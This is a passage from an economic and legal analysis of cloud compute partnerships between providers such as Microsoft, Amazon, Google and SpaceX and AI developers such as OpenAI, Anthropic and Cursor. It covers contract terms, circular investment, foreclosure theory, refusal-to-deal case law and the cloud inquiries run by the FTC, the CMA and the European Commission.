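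The staff named three possible harms. Providers might keep scarce chips and engineers from other developers, developers might find it too costly to switch clouds, and providers might learn things that help their own models. The report supports the first with a provider's 2023 statement that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU time. But chips were in severe shortage that year, and the start-ups might have gone without them even without the partnerships.

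Two of the commissioners supported publication but objected to the chapter on possible harms. Ferguson (2025) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and advised readers to skip the chapter or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". The staff themselves said that measuring the effect on competition was beyond their scope. The descriptions of contract terms are much more reliable because they come from the companies' own documents. But the staff removed names to protect business secrets, so a statement about "at least one" partnership may describe all three or a single unusual one.

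### Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019 OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI was then a research organisation that needed money and very large machines, while Microsoft had a big cloud business that did not depend on OpenAI. The move tied OpenAI to Microsoft technically as well as by contract. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after the agreement.

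By 2020 Microsoft had something to lose too. It had built OpenAI a supercomputer that it described as one of the five largest publicly disclosed in the world. No other customer could use the machine, and FTC staff thought other developers might struggle to adapt to its design.

The companies confirmed the exclusivity in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft then put OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine and office software, so by the spring its own products depended on OpenAI, which in turn depended on Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft had protected itself with rights to OpenAI's technology. In November 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

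Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI became a problem for both companies when Microsoft ran short of capacity. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and in October the press reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow in supplying servers. OpenAI could not get the missing capacity from another provider without Microsoft's consent. Microsoft also had reason to want OpenAI well supplied, because it had a claim on OpenAI's profits. In January 2025 the companies replaced exclusivity for new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another provider if Microsoft declined to supply it.

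OpenAI still needed Microsoft's support to restructure itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that Microsoft would support the change and hold roughly 27 per cent of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. The deal also freed Microsoft to pursue, alone or with other partners, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI matches people at most work.

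Microsoft was by then less important as a gatekeeper, but it was still by far OpenAI's largest supplier. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* discusses OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, including about 81 per cent of the direct cost of serving customers. Half would be $17 billion, well above OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion. The payments probably include Microsoft's share of revenue as well as rent. At $17 billion a year, $250 billion would cover nearly 15 years.

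The remaining exclusivity covered sales. Other companies' software could use OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), the standard way for one program to call another, only on Azure. This conflicted with OpenAI's plans once it had a second large backer. In February 2026, Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which in turn expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years, according to index.vn. OpenAI's chief revenue officer wrote in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership "limits enterprise reach". According to Chatly's *OpenAI and Microsoft End Exclusivity*, the Amazon agreement caused legal tension between OpenAI and Microsoft until the two changed their terms.

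They did so on 27 April. OpenAI (2026) said it could now sell all its products through any cloud, though they would normally appear on Azure first.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of capacity | Microsoft only, then first refusal from January 2025 | OpenAI may rent anywhere, and buys $250 billion more from Azure | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
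| Sale of models through the API | Azure only | Azure only until an expert panel confirms AGI | Any cloud, normally Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI, and runs to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue share paid by OpenAI | Continues until AGI | Continues until the panel confirms AGI | To 2030, with a cap on the total |

OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement in April to make full use of Amazon's sales network. Agreeing cost Microsoft less because it owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI and so gains from what OpenAI sells through Amazon. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue, and fixed dates replaced terms that had depended on when someone declared AGI. The fixed dates protect Microsoft from losing its share of OpenAI's revenue early because of a technical breakthrough, while a cap on the payments limits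 what OpenAI can owe if it grows very fast.

In 2019 Microsoft controlled where OpenAI could run its models. By 2026 it had exchanged nearly all of that control for claims on OpenAI's value, which are worth much more than they were in 2019 and don't require Microsoft to build every data centre OpenAI wants. OpenAI gained the freedom to run its models elsewhere in stages. Each stage came when Microsoft could no longer supply enough capacity or when a rival was offering a great deal of money.

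### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Anthropic never depended on one provider to the same degree. Amazon and Google both invested in exchange for non-voting shares. Amazon became Anthropic's "primary cloud provider" in 2023 and its "primary training partner" in 2024, but Anthropic's current minimum commitment to Google is slightly larger than its commitment to Amazon.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
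| Invested by January 2025 | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Potential financing reported in October 2026 | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud commitment | $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |
| Provider's own AI chip | Trainium | TPU |

Forlini reports the potential financing and adds that Microsoft has also made a significant investment in Anthropic. All three companies buy Anthropic's models as well.

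Both providers wanted a leading developer to use their chips. FTC staff found that at least one provider saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's hardware. Developers also help improve the chips. Anthropic's engineers work with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, on future generations of Trainium. One participant in a partnership estimated that such work had given providers more computing power for their money.

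Amazon did not supply Trainium to other companies' data centres, so Anthropic could use code written for it only on Amazon's cloud. The same was true of Google's TPUs when the FTC staff wrote their report. A financing company has since bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors put the financing company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic can therefore use its TPU software outside Google's cloud, which makes it somewhat less dependent on Google as a cloud provider, though not as a chip designer.

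Amazon's later funding is tied more directly to capacity. Anthropic can borrow from the facility as Amazon meets targets for delivering compute, so the money becomes available at about the same time as the bills arrive. In return, Amazon receives convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) or, after an event such as a stock-market listing, common stock. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's stock-market listing, which would be in May 2029. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion in future share sales.

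Amazon has invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the value of its private-company holdings by $12.3 billion, mostly because of Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum cloud payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year, and much of that will go toward the cost of serving Anthropic. A paper gain can reverse, but it helps explain why a provider might accept a modest rent from a developer it partly owns.

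Britain's competition authority opened inquiries into both partnerships in 2024 and closed them without further action. Non-voting shares give a provider little formal control, which makes such deals harder to treat as mergers. The provider can still have influence as a supplier, which a regulator would miss if it looked only at voting rights.

### How invested money returns as cloud spending

When a developer spends a provider's investment on that provider's cloud, the provider gets part of its money back. The FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a provider invests 4.0 in a developer, which spends all of it on the provider's cloud, and the service costs the provider 2.5. The provider has then given up only 2.5 for shares priced at 4.0:

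real cost of the stake = investment − (returned spending − cost of serving the developer)

The saving depends on the provider having spare chips. In a shortage, if another customer would have paid 4.0 for the same service, the stake costs the provider that 4.0 in lost income. In either case, the provider reports the developer's spending as revenue, which makes demand for its cloud look stronger than if it counted only money from outside.

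The documents FTC staff saw suggest that several companies regarded investments and cloud contracts as linked, though one provider has said publicly that separate teams negotiate them. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. A provider wrote that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner failed, so it expected to recover at least what it had spent on the equipment.

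The two amounts were nearly equal in the first deals but now differ widely. In the table below, the early figures come from the FTC, the OpenAI figures from index.vn, and the 2026 Anthropic financing figures from Forlini.

| Provider and developer | Money from the provider | Developer's cloud commitment | Provider's money as a share of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2023 | $4 billion | $4 billion over five years | 100% |
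| Google and Anthropic, 2023 | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | 85% at most |
| Amazon and OpenAI, 2026 | Up to $50 billion | $138 billion | 36% at most |
| Google and Anthropic, 2026 | Up to $20 billion | At least $121.3 billion | 16% at most |
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2026 | Up to $15 billion | At least $110.0 billion | 14% at most |

The 2026 rows for Anthropic include only potential new financing, because the commitments are also for future years. Even if Anthropic spent all of that financing with the company that provided it, more than four fifths of the minimum payments would have to come from customers or other investors.

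So far Anthropic has hardly needed its investors' money for compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. By contrast, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft exceeded its revenue in 2025, so it must have paid part of its costs with investors' money, though by then much of that came from investors other than Microsoft. OpenAI probably paid Microsoft more that year than Microsoft had invested in it since 2019.

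Some of the money AI developers receive from customers also comes from their own investors. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025, about 2 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, and SoftBank, another investor, paid $867 million. Those sums are small, but the same company can be an investor, supplier and customer, so if AI demand fell, a cloud provider would lose a developer's business just as its shares in that developer dropped in value.

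### SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool made by Anysphere. In 2026, SpaceX went from supplying Cursor's compute to owning Cursor. Cursor had grown quickly by selling access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which then sold competing coding tools. It began training its own models to depend less on theirs, first by adapting an open model and later by training for much longer. kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026) estimated that competing with the best models would cost billions of dollars in compute, if Cursor could get the compute at all.

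On 19 April, Anysphere gave SpaceX an exclusive call option, the right but not the obligation to buy the company, according to the merger filing cited in Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* The two companies signed a separate compute agreement the same day. They announced the partnership two days later, and Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute". *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (Nusca, 2026) described a $10 billion collaboration on AI for coding and office work that gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

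SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2026) is dated 16 June, and the purchase closed in August. Cursor then said the main gain was access to SpaceX's GPUs, which would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

The option was a good way for SpaceX to be paid for capacity. SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion even if training on Colossus made the company worth more, and it could decline to buy if the models disappointed. Meanwhile, Cursor could not sell itself to anyone else. SpaceX's market value also doubled, from $1.25 trillion to $2.5 trillion, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. That reduced the purchase price from about 5 per cent of SpaceX's value to a little over 2 per cent.

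SpaceX obtained its right to buy Cursor on the day it agreed to supply compute, before Cursor had trained anything under the agreement. This suggests that SpaceX did not first make Cursor dependent and then force a sale. If SpaceX had leverage, it came from the compute shortage and Cursor's lack of alternatives in April. Futurum Group's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* claims that Cursor could not have obtained so much training capacity elsewhere at any price. This is probably too strong, since other developers were still signing large contracts that spring, but few providers could have offered that much capacity as quickly.

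Both companies also had reasons for the deal that had little to do with a lack of chips. Cursor was paying Anthropic and OpenAI market prices for models while competing with them for customers, and Futurum Group thinks the resulting pressure on its profits mattered as much as compute. A sale to a company with its own models could ease that pressure, but a lease would not. SpaceX wanted Cursor's records of how programmers edit and accept code, which are useful for training a coding model. It also needed people, because most of xAI's research leaders had left. kwokchain therefore sees the two companies as complements, since SpaceX had chips but few researchers and Cursor had researchers but few chips.

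SpaceX also supplied chips to companies without acquiring them. It signed its first lease with Anthropic two weeks after the Cursor deal, and later rented to Google and Reflection AI. Compute probably explains why Cursor chose SpaceX and agreed to the option in April. The price and the full takeover are easier to explain by Cursor's data, staff and product. The role of compute would be clearer if we knew whether Cursor could have kept the chips without being bought, but the merger filing does not disclose the terms of the compute agreement, as index.vn points out.

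### What a host can learn about a tenant

A data-centre owner learns a lot about a tenant by supplying electricity and sending bills. A large training run keeps its chips busy day and night, with regular bursts of network traffic, while inference rises and falls with users' working hours. From these patterns, a host could estimate how the tenant divides its chips between research and customers and how fast demand is growing. It could also estimate when a long training run has ended, which may mean that a new model is coming. The host couldn't tell from the patterns how the model works or how good it is.

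This information is valuable when the contract comes up for renewal. If SpaceX can see that Anthropic's chips are fully used every weekday morning, it knows that Anthropic would struggle without them, and it can ask for more with less risk of losing the deal.

A host controls the machines, so without safeguards it could see much more of a developer's data. Developers encrypt stored files and network traffic, so a stolen disk or a tapped cable reveals little. But chips normally work on unencrypted data, so someone with full control of a server might copy a model or customers' requests from its memory. Recent Nvidia GPUs support confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates the developer's work from the host's administrators and lets the developer check which software is running before sending its encryption keys. This takes extra engineering and can slow the work down. It also doesn't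 hide power use or the timing and volume of traffic, or prevent the host from turning the machines off.

Contracts can protect some of the information that encryption can't. They can forbid a host to inspect a tenant's data, or to pass usage figures to the team that builds the host's own models. A host that broke these terms could owe damages and lose the trust of its other customers. Contracts are weakest at protecting the kind of information a host sees every day, such as a tenant's growth. A remark about that to a colleague would be almost impossible to prove, while copying a model would leave evidence that might come out in court. Because SpaceX did not file its agreements with Anthropic, outsiders cannot check what limits they contain.

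In the partnerships that FTC staff studied, developers gave cloud providers far more information than the providers could have inferred from usage data. At least one provider received its partner's revenue and customer numbers for sales made outside the provider's cloud, with revenue updated weekly. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure, which would help a provider decide which chips to design and where to build.

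The partnerships also passed on technical knowledge that a cloud provider would not get from a developer that only rents its chips. Under at least one agreement, engineers worked inside the other company, and a respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. One provider planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's. Another saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own models were competitive, and one document mentioned the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI goes further than any of these because it gives Microsoft rights to the models themselves, including their weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

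Anthropic warns in its S-1 that suppliers, particularly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, may "gain insight" into its business, and that this "could inform their competitive strategies", Forlini reports. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that a supplier has misused such information. The FTC documents are better evidence that providers receive this information and value it, though the documents mostly record what providers hoped to do with it.

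Amazon, Google and Microsoft also get information that they wouldn't get from renting out computing capacity alone. Each runs a service that offers customers a choice of models from many developers, including its own. Microsoft's had nearly 1,700 models in 2024. The provider can see which models customers choose, how much they use them and what they are willing to pay for speed or quality, even when it has no partnership with the developer. FTC staff found that at least one provider compared usage of its own models with usage of other developers' models on its service, and used the results in business decisions.

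## When a provider favours its own models

A provider that competes with its tenants can withhold chips from them so that its own models sell better. Economists call this foreclosure. The term covers both refusing to supply an input and supplying it on worse terms, if the aim is to help the supplier's own competing product.

### Telling foreclosure from a shortage

Most refusals in a shortage have explanations other than favouritism. A provider with 100,000 free chips and orders for 150,000 can't fill them all, so it may ration the chips by cutting every order by a third. It may charge more because another customer would pay as much, which is normal pricing for a scarce good. It may also turn away a start-up that might not pay its bills, or one whose project would leave the chips idle half the time.

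The rule for when to rent to a rival gives a more exact test for foreclosure. A provider is making an ordinary business decision if it keeps its chips because its own models would earn more with them than the rent would bring in after running costs. The refusal is foreclosure if the rent after running costs would exceed what its models would earn, and the provider refuses only because the tenant would take its customers. This happened in the earlier bargaining example when the lease would have cost the provider's own models 1.5. The provider would have rented the chips to a company with the same needs and no competing product.

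Outsiders rarely know these figures. A provider can also supply a rival on worse terms rather than refuse outright, and each way of doing so looks much like ordinary business.

| Form | Effect on the developer | Ordinary reason for the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | No capacity from this provider | Other customers have already reserved the chips |
| Higher price | Less money for research, or higher prices for users | Another customer would pay as much |
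| Later delivery | Its next model comes out after the provider's | Construction or chip deliveries are late |
| Older chips | More chips and electricity for the same work | Customers who ordered earlier got the new ones |
| Lower priority | Slow responses or interrupted jobs at busy times | The developer chose a cheaper contract without guaranteed service |

These signs are easy to misread. In its first lease to Anthropic, SpaceX provided mostly older chips and kept newer ones for Grok. But the older chips suited Anthropic's inference, and Google, which also competes with Grok, probably got newer chips from SpaceX a month later.

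### Raising a rival's costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why the milder forms can be profitable. Earlier work on how companies drive out competitors concentrated on price cuts, where a company loses money now and hopes to recover it once the rival has closed. A company that makes its rival's inputs more expensive can gain immediately. The rival has to raise its prices or sell less, so the company can raise its own prices or win some of the rival's customers. The rival doesn't have to go out of business. Roughly, the strategy pays when

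rise in the price the company can charge × its sales volume > rise in its own costs

A provider's costs include any rent it gives up. Suppose it sells $20 billion of AI services a year and could charge 2 per cent more because a rival's model had become more expensive. It would gain $400 million a year, so the strategy would be profitable if the provider lost less than that in rent.

The best-documented example in cloud computing involves software rather than chips. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Microsoft charged Amazon's and Google's clouds much more for some of its main business software than it charged Azure's customers. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026) explains that this makes the software more expensive to use on the rival clouds and weakens them as competitors for customers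 who need it. Microsoft still earns a fee when a customer runs its software on Amazon's cloud, so it gives up less than it would by refusing to supply Amazon.

### The argument that foreclosure gains nothing

From the 1950s, lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago, including Aaron Director and Robert Bork, argued that a monopoly supplier has no reason to shut out a rival, because it can take the profit through the price it charges for the input.

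Suppose one provider owns all the compute, and users will pay $10 for a certain amount of AI work. Apart from compute, the provider's own model costs $4 to run, which leaves it $6. A rival's model does the same work for $3 plus compute, so the rival could pay up to $7 for the compute. The provider would earn more by selling the rival the compute for, say, $6.50 than by refusing and earning $6 from its own model.

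The argument is a useful check on claims that every provider with competing models wants to deny capacity to its tenants, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold. One is that the provider can raise the rent as the tenant succeeds. If an old contract fixed the rent at $5, the provider would earn $1 more each time a user moved to its own model. It would have a reason to deliver capacity late or give the tenant's work low priority, especially if the contract was vague about service. A provider's incentive to favour its own models may therefore be strongest under long contracts signed before demand jumped.

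The Chicago argument also considers only today's sales. A developer with fewer chips has fewer customers now, so it has less revenue to train its next model. It may also be less able to build its own data centres and stop renting. In *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries*, Carlton and Waldman (2002) modelled a monopolist that gives up profit now to keep a rival from growing into a threat to its main business. Google could have such a motive if it expected Claude to replace web searches, although its shares in Anthropic would offset some of the loss.

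A further assumption is that there is only one supplier. Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, studied a market with two suppliers. If one merges with a customer and stops supplying that customer's rival, the other faces less competition and can charge the rival more. Reiffen (1992) objected in a comment on the paper that the merged company would be tempted to start selling to the rival again as soon as the price rose. A cloud provider with idle chips would face the same temptation, so its threat to stop supplying a rival developer is credible only if it can use those chips for other work.

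### When the developer can go elsewhere

AI developers can choose from several cloud providers, which greatly reduces what any one provider can gain by refusing to supply a developer. Suppose a block of capacity supports $10 billion of a developer's sales a year. If the developer loses those sales, a quarter of them go to the provider's own models, and the provider keeps 40 cents of each dollar after all costs. But a provider that refuses must use the chips for something that earns $0.6 billion a year less than the developer's rent. The table compares a developer that can't replace any of the capacity with one that finds 80 per cent of it elsewhere.

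| Billions of dollars a year | No replacement | 80 per cent replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Sales the developer loses | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Sales the provider gains | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Profit on those sales | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Rent given up, after the chips' next best use | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Provider's gain or loss from refusing | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The provider gives up the same rent in both cases, but the gain from refusing falls by four fifths. In general,

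gain from refusing = (1 − share replaced) × profit gained if nothing is replaced − rent given up

In this case, refusing is profitable only if the developer can replace less than 40 per cent of the capacity. If the replacement chips cost more, the developer may raise its prices and lose further sales, but it would have to lose $4 billion on top of the $2 billion before the provider broke even. Other companies would collect most of the benefit, because three quarters of the lost sales would go to other developers or disappear, and the other providers would receive the higher rent.

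Delay may be more profitable than refusal. Suppose the developer needs six months to find replacement chips. If the provider refused to supply it, the provider would earn an extra $0.6 billion from the developer's customers over the first year, equal to the rent it gives up, and would lose $0.4 billion in every later year. If it instead delivered six months late and then supplied the developer normally, it would gain $0.5 billion and give up only $0.3 billion. It would also have a good excuse for the delay, since data centres often open late. Delivery guarantees are therefore valuable to a developer even when it trusts its provider. Anthropic's right to cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered puts Microsoft's future rent at risk, though it doesn't replace the missing chips.

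A stake in the developer offsets the provider's gain from refusing to supply it, just as it offsets the cost of supplying a rival. If the developer keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, a 20 per cent stake would cancel the provider's whole $0.4 billion gain, even if the developer could replace none of the lost capacity. On these invented figures, Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI would be more than enough.

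How much withheld capacity a developer can replace depends mostly on timing. Anthropic has many suppliers and its software runs on several types of chip, so with a year's notice it could probably replace most of what any one supplier withheld. In early 2026, when it was already limiting customers' usage, it could have replaced much less.

### How hyperscalers divide scarce chips

Microsoft has given the clearest public account of how a cloud provider divides its chips. On an earnings call in January 2026, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that new GPUs went first to Microsoft's own applications, such as the Copilot assistants in its office software and on the programming site GitHub. Research and product teams came next, and Azure's customers got the remainder. She said that Azure would have grown by more than 40 per cent, rather than the reported 39 per cent, if it had received all the GPUs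 that Microsoft brought into service in the second half of 2025.

Hood's account shows that Microsoft puts its own products first when chips are scarce. It doesn't show foreclosure, because Copilot may earn more per chip than Azure does. Copilot also uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the chips Microsoft keeps for itself run other developers' models. How Azure divides its share between small customers and developers with large contracts matters more to Anthropic, but Hood did not explain this.

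Amazon's retail business also ran short of GPUs in 2024 and had to delay projects, Business Insider reported in 2025, citing internal documents. Amazon then pooled the retail teams' chips and gave priority to the projects with the best expected return. This suggests that being part of Amazon does not guarantee a team the chips it needs. But the retail business doesn't compete with Claude, so the case is weak evidence of how Amazon would choose between Anthropic and the team that builds Amazon's Nova models.

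Google has responded to its shortage partly by leasing GPUs from SpaceX. It has also promised Anthropic more capacity than Amazon or Microsoft have promised it, measured by Anthropic's minimum payments. If Google wanted to hold Anthropic back, it would be unlikely to sell it so much capacity while renting chips itself. However, Google hasn't said whether the rented GPUs are for its own models or for cloud customers, and the size of a contract doesn't show which customer gets new chips first.

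According to Forlini, Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need compute for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". Like Anthropic's warning about what suppliers might learn, this is a risk factor, not evidence that any of the three has done so. However, Hood's account makes it plausible that Microsoft has.

Anthropic's total compute doesn't suggest that providers have deprived it of capacity. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Anthropic used about three quarters as much compute as Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and it rented almost all of that compute from companies with competing models. A simpler explanation for its shortage in early 2026 is that demand grew much faster than it had planned for. Comparing delivery dates and waiting times for internal and outside orders of similar size would provide better evidence, but only the providers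 or a regulator could do that.

### The law on refusing to supply a rival

Competition law in the United States and the European Union normally lets a company choose its customers, even when it turns away a competitor. The exceptions apply to companies with a great deal of market power.

The leading American exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It ended the arrangement after Highlands rejected a smaller share of the revenue, then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from 20.5 per cent to 11 per cent in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales and annoyed skiers for no convincing reason except to weaken its rival.

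The Supreme Court limited this exception in *Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications law required Verizon, the local telephone monopoly in New York, to share its network with competitors. A customer of one competitor complained that Verizon filled its rivals' orders late to discourage people from switching. The Court held that the alleged delays did not violate antitrust law and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never chosen to sell this access to rivals, so its conduct did not suggest that it was giving up profit to hurt one. The Court also feared that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices, and it said that a monopolist may lawfully charge a monopoly price.

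A cloud provider that stopped supplying a developer would resemble the company in *Aspen Skiing* more than Verizon, because it sells capacity to the public and might already have a profitable contract with the developer. Milder forms of favouritism would be harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court decided in *linkLine* (2009) that a company with no duty to supply a rival generally has no duty to offer it good terms either.

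The European rule comes from *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted access to a larger competitor's home-delivery network, the only national one. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, it has no objective justification, and the service is indispensable. The publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they were less convenient, so the delivery network was not indispensable. By the same reasoning, a developer that could replace 80 per cent of its capacity would probably lose.

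European law has since become more favourable to such a developer. In 2025, the Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app compatible with Android Auto, its software for car displays. The Court decided that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform for others to use as well as for itself. Cloud providers build data centres to rent out, so a developer could argue that this ruling applies to them.

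A shortage of chips could be a defence. When oil was scarce in 1973 and 1974, BP cut deliveries to a Dutch purchasing cooperative more sharply than to other customers. The European Commission called this an abuse, but the Court of Justice overturned the decision in 1978 because the cooperative was only an occasional customer and BP could put its regular ones first. A provider might similarly defend serving its long-term customers before a newcomer.

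Market power would usually be the hardest thing for a developer to prove. American courts rarely find a monopoly when a company has less than half of the market, and the European Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40 per cent. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has about 28 per cent of the world cloud market, Azure 21 per cent and Google 14 per cent (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*). SpaceX's share is presumably far smaller. A developer could propose a narrower market, such as large blocks of AI chips available within three months, but courts look for lasting power and might not accept a temporary shortage as evidence of it. For most developers, a contract with firm delivery dates offers better protection than competition law.

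### Inquiries into cloud markets

Regulators don't have to rely on the courts' rules about refusals. Britain and the European Union have newer laws that let regulators impose duties on large digital companies in advance. In the United States, the FTC is using its older powers to investigate Microsoft. The table shows where the inquiries stood in early December 2026.

| Authority | Subject | Latest step | What comes next |
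|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Microsoft's software licensing, cloud and AI products | Demands to competitors, reported in February 2026 | No public deadline |
| CMA | Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | Request for evidence on 19 November 2026 | Progress update in spring 2027 |
| CMA | Microsoft's business software | Proposed special status on 16 October 2026 | Final decision by 13 February 2027 |
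| European Commission | AWS and Azure | Gatekeeper status on 8 December 2026 | Compliance within six months |
| European Commission | Whether its digital rules suit cloud services | Investigation still open | Findings on whether the rules are adequate |

The FTC is investigating whether Microsoft has illegally monopolised large parts of business computing. Microsoft confirmed a ProPublica report that the agency had sent it a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. Most of the questions were about software licensing, particularly in connection with the cloud business, according to Fortune (2025). As the inquiry widened, at least half a dozen competitors also received demands, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). There was no public sign by early December that the FTC had brought a case. The agency's study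 of AI partnerships is separate.

In Britain, the CMA studied the cloud market for almost two years and concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power, with up to 40 per cent of British cloud spending apiece. Its *Cloud services market investigation* recommended considering both companies for strategic market status, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA's board chose a quicker route and accepted voluntary changes. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, points out that the CMA's own investigation had recommended the binding route.

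By October both companies had dropped their fees for customers moving data to another provider. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they had also begun connecting their data centres directly to competitors', starting with Google's. The CMA wants the two companies to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move applications between them. In November the CMA asked cloud developers for evidence on both subjects, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The CMA has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

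These changes would help an ordinary business more than a large AI developer. A company that wants to leave Azure can usually find room on another cloud, so fees and incompatible software may be its main obstacles. To switch clouds, Anthropic also has to find a very large number of available chips and adapt its code to them. The CMA expects AI coding tools to reduce the work of switching somewhat. They could make the code easier to adapt, but they wouldn't relieve a shortage of chips.

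The CMA has gone further on Microsoft's software, where it saw no material progress on the prices that Amazon and Google pay. It has proposed strategic market status for Windows, Office and related products, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets the February deadline for a final ruling. If the CMA confirms the status, it plans to look early at how Microsoft licenses software to rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Microsoft disagrees and describes its products, including Copilot, as open and interoperable. The case could matter to Anthropic and OpenAI as sellers of office assistants, even if it has no effect on their supply of chips.

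The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the cloud itself. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission made AWS and Azure the first cloud services named as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law for the largest digital platforms. Neither had met the law's automatic thresholds, which are based on user numbers, because cloud companies sell mainly through business contracts. The Commission therefore opened investigations in November 2025 and told both companies in June 2026 that they qualified, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The Commission found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to switch, and that heavy investment in AI is strengthening the two companies' position.

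AWS and Azure must now let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and must not obstruct switching between software services on their clouds. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 10 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Kirkwood notes that few of the law's other articles were written with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law suits them.

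One article of the law could help AI developers directly, because it forbids a gatekeeper to use non-public data that business customers generate on its service to compete with them. That might stop Amazon from using Anthropic's usage figures to plan its own models, though the Commission would have to detect the violation. The law's requirement of fair and equal access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so it doesn't give developers a right to chips. Amazon could still give its own model teams the newest Trainium chips first.

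## Cutting a developer off

A developer that loses a data centre can still run its models wherever it finds suitable chips, if it has kept copies elsewhere. The harm depends on how much warning it gets, what it was running there and how soon it can find replacement capacity.

### From notice to shutdown

Suppose a developer uses 30,000 chips to serve customers and 70,000 for research, which is roughly how Anthropic divided its compute spending in early 2026. A provider gives 90 days' notice that it will take back 40,000 of the 100,000 chips. In the first days, engineers list everything that runs at the affected site, while managers ask the provider for more time and ask other providers for chips.

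If the developer can't replace all the chips, it has to choose what to stop. Small experiments and data processing usually go first, because engineers can restart them later and lose little. Large training runs go next, then service to free users and ordinary subscribers. Service to business customers whose contracts guarantee a level of service goes last. In this example, the developer could still serve everyone with 30,000 of its remaining 60,000 chips, but its research would shrink from 70,000 chips to 30,000.

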